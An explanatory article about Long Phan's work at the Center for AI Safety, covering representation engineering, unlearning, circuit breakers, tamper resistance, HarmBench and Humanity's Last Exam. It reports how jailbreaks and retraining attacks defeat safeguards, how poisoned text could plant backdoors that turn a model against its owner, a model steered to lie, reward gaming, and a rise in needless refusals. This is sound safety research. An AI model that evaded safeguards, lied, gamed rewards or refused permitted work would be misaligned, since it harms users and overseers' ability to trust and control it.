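# Long Phan's Place in the Center for AI Safety's Research Program

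## Long Phan's role and the center's research agenda

Long Phan (Phan Nguyen Hoang Long in Vietnamese) is a research engineer at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI could harm whole societies and helps other researchers enter the field. The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks directs it. Phan is the first-listed author of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge for AI models, and a co-author of fourteen other CAIS papers from October 2023 to September 2026. Some of those papers have dozens of authors, so their findings are the work of whole teams. The views on research that shape the center's choices are mostly Hendrycks's, and Phan may or may not share them.

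### From language models to AI safety

After secondary school in Ho Chi Minh City, Phan moved to the United States in 2015 and began studying electrical engineering at Case Western Reserve University. In the VnExpress profile *Meet the Vietnamese engineer shaping AI’s toughest test for Elon Musk’s vision*, Khanh Linh (2025) traces Phan's interest in AI to an internship after his first year of college, when he worked on a virtual assistant for the Vietnamese company Zalo. He switched to computer science and spent two years reading research papers daily and rebuilding the code of the leading ones to see how they worked.

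Phan's early jobs were mostly in language processing. The Org's staff-directory profile *Long Phan* lists work on a tool that picks out names in Vietnamese conversation and on a biomedical model at the US National Cancer Institute, as well as stints at Samsung, Twitter and the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He graduated in 2022 and joined CAIS in March 2023. He was still there in September 2026, when *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) listed the center as his affiliation.

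A language model is a large neural network that learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. This enables it to answer questions or write code. Training adjusts the model's parameters, billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use it. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning an input into an answer, and they differ for every input. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make a model refuse requests for help with weapons. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

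### What the center will and won't work on

According to its *CAIS AI Safety Research* page, the Center for AI Safety chooses projects that aim to build "foundational benchmarks and methods" and avoids research that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general.

A more capable model misreads fewer instructions and makes fewer mistakes, so almost any advance in capability can look like an advance in safety. But the same advance can make the model more useful to an attacker, and AI companies have commercial reasons to pursue it without a nonprofit's help.

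*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which Hendrycks wrote with the CAIS researcher Mantas Mazeika, turns the rule into a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own work. They must explain how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and name a way it could speed up capabilities or bring a catastrophe closer. They tick one box if the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, such as reasoning, planning or helpfulness, and another if general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts skill at the task.

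Humanity's Last Exam is hard to reconcile with that last box, because few skills seem more closely tied to education than answering expert academic questions. The exam only measures that skill, but Hendrycks thinks benchmarks influence a field's direction, so measuring it may not be harmless.

### Hendrycks's case for benchmarks

In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, the center's first employee, start from the claim that metrics drive machine learning, since researchers work on what they can score. Anyone who wants more researchers to work on a neglected safety problem therefore has to turn a vague worry into a number that rises with progress.

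This reflects Dan Hendrycks's view of deep learning as a science. In a September 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he compared AI models to economies and ecosystems, whose workings nobody can fully trace. His best-known invention, a small formula called GELU that many language models use, spread because it performed better, and he offered only loose intuitions about why. If researchers can't use theory to identify good ideas in advance, they need a fair way to test many of them with few resources.

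Hendrycks described in an interview how he came to build MMLU, a 57-subject exam for language models. Models kept beating new tests of language understanding within months, and they were starting to do well on an ethics test he was building. He tried legal questions, which were much harder for them, and then decided to include nearly any exam written for people. Collecting the questions took about a month of copying and pasting. Some language researchers objected that the exam would reward memorization, but it became a standard benchmark. By the time of the interview, the best models scored in the high 80s, close to the 90% that Hendrycks estimated for very strong test-takers in each subject. Humanity's Last Exam was meant to replace MMLU.

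Much of the advice from Hendrycks and Woodside is practical. A benchmark usually needs a few thousand questions for researchers to reliably detect a one-point improvement. It should give a single overall score, be hard for current models, and not need human graders. The code has to be easy to use, because researchers who can't understand it may give up. These qualities multiply, so one bad flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent benchmark. This partly explains how a research engineer ends up as first author, since a clumsy submission site or grading script could waste a very good idea.

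The Center for AI Safety essay also acknowledges that researchers can solve a benchmark by exploiting a quirk of the test, without solving the underlying problem. Other tests measure dangerous abilities. In an interview for the AI2050 fellowship program's *Community Perspective*, Hendrycks described a project in which virology PhD students photographed their lab benches and petri dishes and asked a model what to do next. A model that answers well could coach an amateur through making a virus, so a higher score on this test indicates greater risk.

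Governments can use Humanity's Last Exam as a warning, and companies can use it as a target. Khanh Linh and Minh Nga (2026) reported in *Vietnamese engineer co-leads Nature paper introducing Humanity's Last Exam for AI* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used it while developing its Grok 4 model. If metrics drive the field, publishing a hard new capability benchmark probably contributes to capability gains. The natural defense, that companies would have raised these capabilities anyway and the public is better off being able to watch, seems plausible, but it depends on a guess about what companies would otherwise have done, which the questionnaire can't settle.

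According to its *Work overview*, the Center for AI Safety also runs the SafeBench competition, which offers $250,000 in prizes for new benchmarks that assess and reduce AI risks.

### The four problems

The agenda for what to measure predates Phan's arrival. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the technical work into four problems and called for new benchmarks.

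**Robustness** means building models that hold up against attackers and in situations unlike their training. A self-driving car, for example, may obey a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down, which a human driver would know to ignore. The authors complained that researchers studying attacks had concentrated on one tidy version of the problem, in which the attacker may alter an input only slightly, a limit that someone disguising malicious software has no reason to obey.

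**Monitoring** means finding out what a model is doing and what it can do. It includes detecting malicious use, checking whether a model's stated confidence is accurate (it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain), getting models to assert only what they believe, and searching for hidden functions such as backdoors. A backdoor is a harmful behavior that an attacker plants during training and later triggers with a chosen signal.

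**Alignment** is the problem of building models that represent and safely pursue human values, which are hard to write down. **Systemic safety** uses machine learning to reduce broader risks to how people handle AI systems, for example by defending against cyberattacks.

The authors wanted this work to start early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. It is unclear how well that figure applies to neural networks, since Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect older safety methods to fail on systems whose behavior comes from learned numbers instead of written instructions. Their other argument, which doesn't depend on the figure, is that competition tempts companies to cut corners. Their example is Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

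The paper barely discusses human extinction. In a later forum post, Hendrycks and his co-author explained that this was deliberate because much of the academic audience would not have been receptive. The post presents work on many of the same problems as a way to reduce existential risk.

### Phan's papers from 2023 to 2026

Phan's first papers at the center mainly present methods for changing models, and other people are the lead authors. From January 2025 he is joint first author of three papers, each of which introduces a benchmark. This shift has exceptions. HarmBench, from early 2024, is already a benchmark, and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method as well as a test. The range of subjects also widened with *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), which lists Phan as ninth author and studies whether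 models behave as though things can go well or badly for them.

Dates and author order below follow the center's research page, which lists no authors for the circuit-breakers paper. The match to the four problems is approximate.

| Date | Paper | Phan's place | Part of the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Representation Engineering | 2nd | Monitoring and alignment: reading and steering a model's internals |
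| Feb 2024 | HarmBench | 2nd | Robustness: attacks on refusal |
| Mar 2024 | WMDP | 10th | Misuse: measuring and removing hazardous knowledge |
| Jul 2024 | Circuit Breakers | co-author | Robustness: interrupting harmful output |
| Jul 2024 | Safetywashing | 5th | Checking the safety benchmarks themselves |
| Aug 2024 | Tamper-Resistant Safeguards | 3rd | Robustness: safeguards that survive retraining |
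| Jan 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | joint 1st of four | Monitoring: expert knowledge |
| Feb 2025 | Utility Engineering | 7th | Alignment: models' values |
| Apr 2025 | Virology Capabilities Test | 5th | Monitoring: dangerous skills |
| Oct 2025 | A Definition of AGI | 16th | Conceptual: defining general capability |
| Oct 2025 | Remote Labor Index | 29th | Monitoring: automation of paid work |
| Apr 2026 | *AI Wellbeing* | 9th | Outside the four problems |
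| May 2026 | *Reducing Political Manipulation* | joint 1st of two | Alignment: even-handedness |
| May 2026 | AI Deterrence by Betrayal | 6th | Conceptual: strategy between rivals |
| Sep 2026 | *CheatBench* | joint 1st of three | Alignment: reward gaming |

In the political paper, Phan and colleagues give a model the same request about matched subjects from opposite political sides. GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-part indictment when asked to criticize Christianity, but when asked to criticize Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered narrower points with more caveats. Either answer might look reasonable alone, so a reader can see the bias only by comparing them.

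One AI judge compares such pairs for slanted rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques, and another grades each answer for helpfulness. The training rewards both because a model rewarded only for balance learns to hedge everything, and rewarding only helpfulness teaches it to go along with whichever side is asking. After training on roughly 500 prompts of each kind, the small model Qwen3-14B's scores rose from 20.9% to 61.5% on balance and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best frontier model in the comparison, scored 47.4% and 87.6%.

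That comparison favors the trained model because it had been trained against the same list of techniques. A different kind of test, which infers how much a model values the lives of people in different groups, gives better evidence of improvement. After training, the model's valuations were closer to equal across race, religion, political orientation and public figures. The name of the helpfulness measure, "Helpfulness Consistency", is misleading because the measure is an average over single answers. A model that helped one side fully and the other by half would score the same as one whose lapses were split evenly between them.

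The wellbeing paper is further from the 2021 agenda. Ren and colleagues measure what they call functional wellbeing, meaning that a model treats some experiences as good for it and others as bad. They find that separate ways of measuring it agree more as models get larger, but they don't claim that current models are conscious. The center's director, Hendrycks, is nonetheless wary of rights for AI. He told AI2050 that if people start saying AIs deserve rights, humans would no longer be in charge, and that this should concern everyone.

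*AI Deterrence by Betrayal* proposes a use for backdoors, which Hendrycks and his co-authors had treated in 2021 as a hazard to find and remove. According to the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *The Pope’s Encyclical & AI Betrayal Could Deter Reckless AI Use*, the paper argues that rivals can turn a model against its owner, for instance by planting poisoned text online for developers to scrape, and that developers can't reliably keep it out. Fear of betrayal might make governments and companies slower to hand AI high-stakes work. One worry is that this deterrent works only while AI systems remain easy to corrupt, and most of Phan's other papers are meant to make them harder to corrupt.

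### What Phan has said about the work

Phan's few public remarks come mostly from the two VnExpress articles. In February 2025 he said of Humanity's Last Exam that "this will influence AI safety policies and competition among tech companies." A year later, after *Nature* published the exam, he told Khanh Linh and Minh Nga that it gives policymakers a shared reference point for discussing where AI is heading, what the risks are and how to regulate it. Neither article mentions a policy that the exam has changed, so its influence on policy is still a hope. His remark about competition fits the worry that a capability benchmark also gives companies something to compete on.

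Phan also thinks AI should pass the exam before people trust it with advanced roles in research, engineering and running systems. This is compatible with Hendrycks's statement to The Cognitive Revolution that a model could complete the exam without being able to act well as an agent, since passing would be only a minimum requirement.

Phan said that more than 1,000 academics contributed, and that he built the website for them, managed the systems behind it and evaluated the AI models' performance. He had to study advanced mathematics, physics and chemistry to keep the questions sound, and he said keeping all the experts satisfied was extremely difficult. Trinh Hoang Trieu, a Google DeepMind researcher and early mentor to Phan, told Khanh Linh that Phan excels at working with large teams on complex projects.

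Phan had offers from leading AI companies but, by the same account, stayed at CAIS to keep learning from Hendrycks. In 2026 he said he planned to keep working in AI safety, which he expects to be decisive in how AI affects society.

The record is thin, and both articles are admiring and rely heavily on Phan's own account. The first describes Phan as leading the exam, although he is one of four joint first authors; the second more accurately calls him a co-lead. Khanh Linh places him at Twitter during the layoffs that followed Musk's takeover in late 2022, while The Org dates the internship to the summer of that year. Phan does not discuss representation engineering, unlearning or circuit breakers in either article, so his own opinion of the methods he helped to build is missing.

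## Changing a model's internals to make it safer

Developers mostly make language models safer by training their outputs, rewarding them for refusing harmful requests. The knowledge behind the refused answer stays in the model, so anyone with a working jailbreak (an input that gets past the refusal) can still reach it. Three of Phan's early projects at CAIS instead work on the model's representations, the patterns of activations that encode what it is processing. Representation engineering reads and steers these patterns. Unlearning scrambles them when the subject is dangerous, and circuit breakers do much the same when the model starts to write something harmful.

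A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the token as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions. The methods below depend on the direction and length of these arrows.

### Finding a direction for honesty

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) looked for whole concepts, such as honesty or risk, in the activity of many neurons at once. Other researchers start from single neurons and their connections and work upward, and the two groups disagree about which approach will succeed. Phan is second of the paper's 21 authors and one of five who share equal credit after Andy Zou.

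To find a direction for honesty, the team gave a model the same true statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They recorded the activations both times and subtracted one set from the other. Since the two inputs otherwise match, the difference should mostly reflect honesty. They repeated this with usually 5 to 128 examples and applied principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction along which points vary most, to the differences.

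To measure honesty in a new representation, the team multiplied it by the honesty direction, entry by entry, and added up the products. A high total means the representation points toward honesty. With this score, they could identify which instruction the model had received in over 90% of examples not used to find the direction. They also summed the scores across 20 middle layers to make a lie detector. It responded to deliberate falsehoods and hallucinations, but also to passages where the model was only weighing the consequences of a lie. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless answer. Detectors like these may partly track a topic, which would make them less reliable for catching bad intentions.

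Steering uses the same direction. Adding it to the activations while the model writes pushes the model toward honest answers, and subtracting it can make the model lie about the world's highest mountain. A stronger version runs each new input under both instructions and computes a new direction from the difference, which takes more than three times as much computation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat popular misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 35.9% to 54.0%. The fixed direction reached 42.4%, and telling the model in its prompt to be more truthful had not worked.

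Zou and colleagues took the gain as evidence that the model had known the right answers and been dishonest. The result doesn't seem to require dishonesty. A model could represent the right answer internally but repeat a misconception because its training text is full of them, which wouldn't be much like lying.

In the paper's test on representations of how good or bad a situation is, one statistical method found the direction that best sorted the examples, but adding that direction to the activations barely changed what the model wrote. A direction that predicts a concept may not be one the model uses, so the paper recommends intervening on the activations as well as measuring them.

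Llama 2 is long out of date, but the approach caught on. By 2025 it had its own survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, which keeps the division into reading and control. Steering has proved erratic, though. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for geometric signs that steering will fail and examines the limits of treating a concept as a single straight direction.

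### Removing knowledge of weapons

Steering has to be applied each time a model runs, but training can build a change into the model's parameters. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used training to remove hazardous knowledge from models. Phan is listed tenth among the paper's more than fifty authors.

The researchers first needed a way to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, with 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The set cost over $200,000 to develop. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of something hazardous. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, and 122 of the removed biology questions served as a private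 check. Models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the proxy works. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would want, but a high score is harder to interpret because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan.

The unlearning method went through two versions. The first, CUT, pushed the representations of hazardous text along a direction built from topic keywords. Its successor, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), picks a random direction *u* and keeps it fixed. RMU compares a copy of the model in training ("new") with a frozen copy ("original") at one chosen layer, and minimizes the sum of two losses:

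Forget loss = average of ‖new − *c*·*u*‖² over tokens of hazardous text

Retain loss = average of ‖new − original‖² over tokens of ordinary text

Total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars mean the length of an arrow, so each loss is a squared distance. The forget loss is small when every hazardous token produces roughly the same long, meaningless arrow, which makes it hard for later layers to extract useful information. The number *c* sets the arrow's length. The retain loss is small when ordinary text from Wikipedia produces the same arrows as it did before the model was changed, and α sets the weight of this loss.

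The team tested both versions on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Guessing would score 25% in every column. The starting scores differ slightly, probably because the question set changed between releases.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before CUT | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| After CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
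| Before RMU | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |

CUT lowered the overall MMLU score only slightly, but the loss was uneven across subjects. Accuracy in college biology barely changed, while accuracy in virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing, and in computer security from 63% to 50%. Vaccine researchers and network defenders would ask about these two subjects. Li and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested that companies give approved experts access to the original model. They also excluded chemistry from their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks.

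*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) later tested RMU on a harder case of this kind, in which the hazardous text and the text to be kept were closely entangled. RMU lowered the average WMDP score only from 54.7% to 44.8%, while the paper's own variant lowered it to 37.7%. Real dual-use science is probably closer to this setting than to a comparison of virology papers with Wikipedia.

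### Is the knowledge gone?

A score near chance doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, since a model that still holds it but can't retrieve it would score the same. To look for traces of it, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick the right answer from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated jailbreak search on a larger model. The search quickly broke the original version but got gibberish from the unlearned one, although they tried it on only two questions.

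*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* attributes much of RMU's effect to flooding the model's activations with junk. Removing the junk restored a large share of the hazardous knowledge. Some remained inaccessible even then, so RMU also appears to have a deeper effect.

Two papers from 2025 report results more favorable to RMU than their titles suggest. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* found that RMU held up under prompt changes that recovered much of the knowledge another method had supposedly erased. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* found that hazardous knowledge was harder to extract from an RMU model than from the original when the model wrote freely. Both results matter for a company whose users can only send messages to its model, which is the situation RMU's inventors had in mind, but neither shows that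 the knowledge is gone from the parameters.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, apply a stricter standard to unlearning in general. They test whether an unlearned model's internals match those of a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Across several methods, the two often differ by more than retrained models normally differ from each other, which leaves a risk that further training will bring the information back. Tests of outputs alone therefore tend to overestimate forgetting.

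WMDP has held up better than RMU, the method published with it. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still used WMDP as a benchmark, with RMU as a baseline, and outperformed RMU on both small models it tested.

### Interrupting harmful output

Unlearning is more useful against harms that depend on specialized knowledge than against harassment or fraud, which require no rare facts. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) extended RMU to harmful output in general. Phan is second of ten authors, and Zou led the work while at the security company Gray Swan AI.

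The team criticized refusal training for protecting only the point where a model would refuse. Once a jailbreak gets the model past that point, nothing stops it from finishing the answer. Attackers can keep inventing new jailbreaks, but all of them rely on the representations that produce harmful text, so the team applied the safeguard to those representations.

The training needs two sets of examples. One contains harmful answers, often with the requests removed, because a model that saw the request would refuse and never enter the harmful state. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse well, examples of proper refusals. Each set has its own loss:

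Rerouting loss = max(0, cosine of the angle between original and new), on harmful text

Retain loss = ‖new − original‖, on ordinary text

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers and some harmful text produced the activation (3, 4). Before training, the new model is an exact copy of the original, so the cosine between their activations is (9 + 16) / (5 × 5) = 1 and the rerouting loss is 1. Training then moves the new model's activation to (4, −3). The cosine is now (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, so the loss is also 0. The activation has the same length as before, but no component in the original direction, which later layers could continue from. Moving it further, to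 (−3, −4), would make the cosine −1 but leave the loss at 0, so the rerouting loss doesn't push it there. Ordinary text that produced (1, 2) in the original model must still produce (1, 2) to keep its retain loss at 0.

The rerouting loss has more weight early in training, and the two losses have equal weight by the end. Unlike RMU, the method doesn't need careful tuning of a random vector's length. When the team tried RMU's loss here, training did not converge.

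They tested the result on HarmBench, the center's own benchmark for refusal, using attacks that the training had not included. Averaged over all conditions, Mistral 7B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Scores on standard capability tests fell by less than 1%. Similar training cut an AI agent's harmful actions by more than 80% when the test forced the agent to begin the action.

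The capability scores don't capture the increase in needless refusals. On a sample of real user conversations, the rate of these refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. The added safety may justify the increase, but users would notice it. Protection depended on how closely the type of harm resembled the training examples. The work covered only single exchanges, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who builds up to a request over a long conversation.

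A side experiment suggests that changing the model may not be essential. The team trained a small classifier to detect harm in the model's activations and then stop the model. In a smaller set of tests on Llama 3, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against this classifier and 3.1% against circuit breakers. The classifier's test was easier because no attacker was trying to fool it specifically.

Within weeks, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported a 100% success rate against the released models for an attacker with full access to them. Zou and colleagues had called that type of access unrealistically strong, but had reported success rates of only 9.6% and 15.7% under it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) lists circuit breakers among several defenses that act on a model's representations and that determined attackers have bypassed. It accepts claims that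 such a defense works only if the defense has been tested by attackers who adapt to it. Circuit breakers still make casual jailbreaking harder, but they have not ended the contest between attackers and defenders, as was hoped.

### When anyone can retrain the model

The methods described so far assume that an attacker won't change the model's parameters, which nobody can guarantee for an open-weight model. Li and colleagues had already found that further training restored the cybersecurity knowledge their method had removed.

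In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) retrained protected copies of Llama 3 8B in up to 26 ways to measure how much of the protection survived. Retraining raised the RMU-protected model's average biosecurity score from 31.2% to 64.9%, close to the 70.5% of a model with no protection. The model protected with circuit breakers complied with 84.8% of harmful requests after retraining, compared with 72.5% for a model that had only ordinary refusal training.

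Their answer, on which Phan is third author, is called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It rehearses the attack during training:

1. Start from a model that already has a safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. Make a copy and retrain it briefly, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how much dangerous ability the copy has regained.
4. Adjust the parameters of the starting model so that the same attack would achieve less, while a retain loss holds its ordinary representations in place.
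5. Repeat, with a variety of simulated attacks.

The results depended heavily on what step 3 measured. When the team rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors large, it learned to resist only the first few steps of retraining. Rewarding it for keeping the copy as uncertain as possible eventually blocked the simulated attack from start to finish.

After real retraining attacks, TAR's average biosecurity score was 35.2%, far below RMU's 64.9%. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and attacks unlike those simulated in training sometimes succeeded.

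Circuit breakers and TAR did poorly in later tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, including released versions protected by each method, and searched for the most effective settings for each attack. In the worst case, every model scored at least 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 while keeping most of its general ability. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) makes the claim in its title about TAR and a newer competing defense. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review finding that papers on such defenses often report resistance to thousands of retraining steps, while the best result in outside tests was several hundred.

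The best alternative so far is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering hazardous biology out of the training data. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small classifier then checked them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did not visibly harm unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times what the team got from protections added after training, which included circuit breakers. The team left out TAR because they considered it too computationally demanding and delicate.

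This comparison also helps show whether unlearning erases knowledge or hides it. If an unlearned model recovers quickly when retrained, it may have kept the knowledge, or the retraining may have taught it the subject again. The filtered models never learned the subject, so their retraining time shows roughly how long learning it for the first time takes. If an unlearned model recovers in a small fraction of that time, it probably still had most of the knowledge.

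In 2024, Li and colleagues had given filtering little weight, partly because users could retrain a model to recover the knowledge. That objection later proved to apply more strongly to their own method, RMU. Their work still made the filter possible, because O'Brien and colleagues took its keywords from the biology papers collected for RMU and used WMDP to check the results.

Filtering can't help a model that has already been trained, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breakers helped with the second problem, so the two methods work better together than alone. But none of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the dangerous information to look up.

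## Measuring refusal, expert knowledge and cheating

Circuit breakers held up well in their inventors' tests but failed completely in Schwinn's a few weeks later. Such reversals happen because a result depends on who attacks, what access they have and what they count as a success. A shared benchmark sets most of those choices in advance, so different teams can compare their results.

### Refusal under attack

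AI companies look for ways around their own models' refusals before release, a practice they call red teaming. By early 2024 researchers had automated much of this work, but they had no common way to score it. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different test setups. One neglected setting was the maximum length of the model's answers. Changing it could move the measured success rate by up to 30%, which made comparisons between papers close to meaningless.

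HarmBench fixes the length of model answers at 512 tokens and tests every attack method on the same 510 harmful requests, 110 of which include an image. It measures the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model carries out the harmful request. The team based the requests on the usage policies of four AI companies and made sure that many required more than a search engine could supply. One request includes a profile of a fictional voter and asks for an email persuading her of a false story about election fraud.

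Attackers and defenders both have an incentive to exploit a weak grader. The team therefore tested candidate graders on awkward cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies, or a harmful passage unrelated to the request. Many graders from earlier papers failed. The team also set aside 100 requests for development and barred researchers from tuning their methods on the other 410.

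Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. No attack worked against all of them, no defense stopped every attack, and larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones. Good results against one attack are therefore very weak evidence that a model will resist others. HarmBench results have the same limit, because the benchmark can only include attacks that already exist.

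### How Humanity's Last Exam was built

HarmBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, while Humanity's Last Exam tests its expert knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best models had scored above 90% on the exam's predecessor, MMLU. CAIS built the exam with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. Contributors came from more than 500 institutions. Each question had to be original, hard to look up and answerable in a few words, and had to come with a full solution. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

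Contributors first had to test each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If a question required an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the organizers allowed one model to be right, since it might have guessed.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to review. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve the questions and picked out the good ones, which left about 6,000 candidates, according to the *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Organizers and trained experts made the final choice. They published 2,500 questions and kept others private to check later whether models had merely memorized the public ones. Mathematics makes up 41% of the public set. Biology and medicine,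 the next largest group, make up 11%.

Another model, o3-mini, grades each final answer by comparing it with the official one, and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. Automatic grading is cheap and consistent, but it rules out open-ended questions. Phan and colleagues accept that a high score wouldn't by itself show that a model can do research.

### Scores and confidence

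For each answer, the model also gives its confidence from 0% to 100%. Calibration error measures how far that confidence is from the truth. If a model is 90% confident on a batch of questions and gets 20% of them right, the gap is 70 points. To combine the gaps into one figure, evaluators group answers by confidence and take a root mean square:

Calibration error = √(sum over groups of: share of answers × gap²)

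If half the answers have a gap of 70 points and the other half a gap of 40, the error is √(0.5 × 4,900 + 0.5 × 1,600), or about 57 points.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Used to screen questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | Yes |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 | No |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80 | No |
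| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | No |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | No |

The screening makes the first three models look worse than they are. Their scores were almost bound to start near zero, because the organizers removed the questions they could answer. Removing those questions also inflates their calibration error, because it discards their confident correct answers and keeps their confident mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini give a fairer baseline for early 2025. They were badly overconfident too, so the overconfidence was not just an effect of the screening.

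Accuracy rose with the length of a model's reasoning up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. Models may write the most when they are stuck, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that longer reasoning hurts accuracy.

In early 2025, Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% on their benchmark by the end of the year. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* no longer includes that forecast, and the highest score it lists is GPT-5's 25.3%. Its results table includes no models from the last months of 2025, so it doesn't show whether the forecast came true.

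GPT-5's score is also a poor guide to the models of late 2026. *CheatBench*, a September 2026 paper by Phan and colleagues, cites an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Models that can solve it probably score far above 25% on an exam that is two-fifths mathematics. Comparing newer scores requires knowing whether the model could search the web and whether it answered all the questions or only the text ones.

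### Wrong answers in the exam

Screening questions against models can let through questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all of those got through, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 16%. Human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but the organizers didn't expect them to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

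In July 2025 the research lab FutureHouse published an audit whose title claimed that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, in which several experts examined each question and its author could reply. They found disagreement on about 18% of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure rose to 25% when they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer objected, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method.

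They estimate 15.4% for the whole public set, based on a sample of 200 questions, with a margin of error of roughly five points either way. They had also rewarded outsiders for reporting errors and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full. They promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, to fix mistakes and add questions.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts it takes to overturn an answer. The organizers fairly point out that one reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that settles the matter. They also argue that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard for outsiders to verify. This defense is less reassuring, because the exam's answers are supposed to be "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and an answer that only its author can confirm meets neither requirement.

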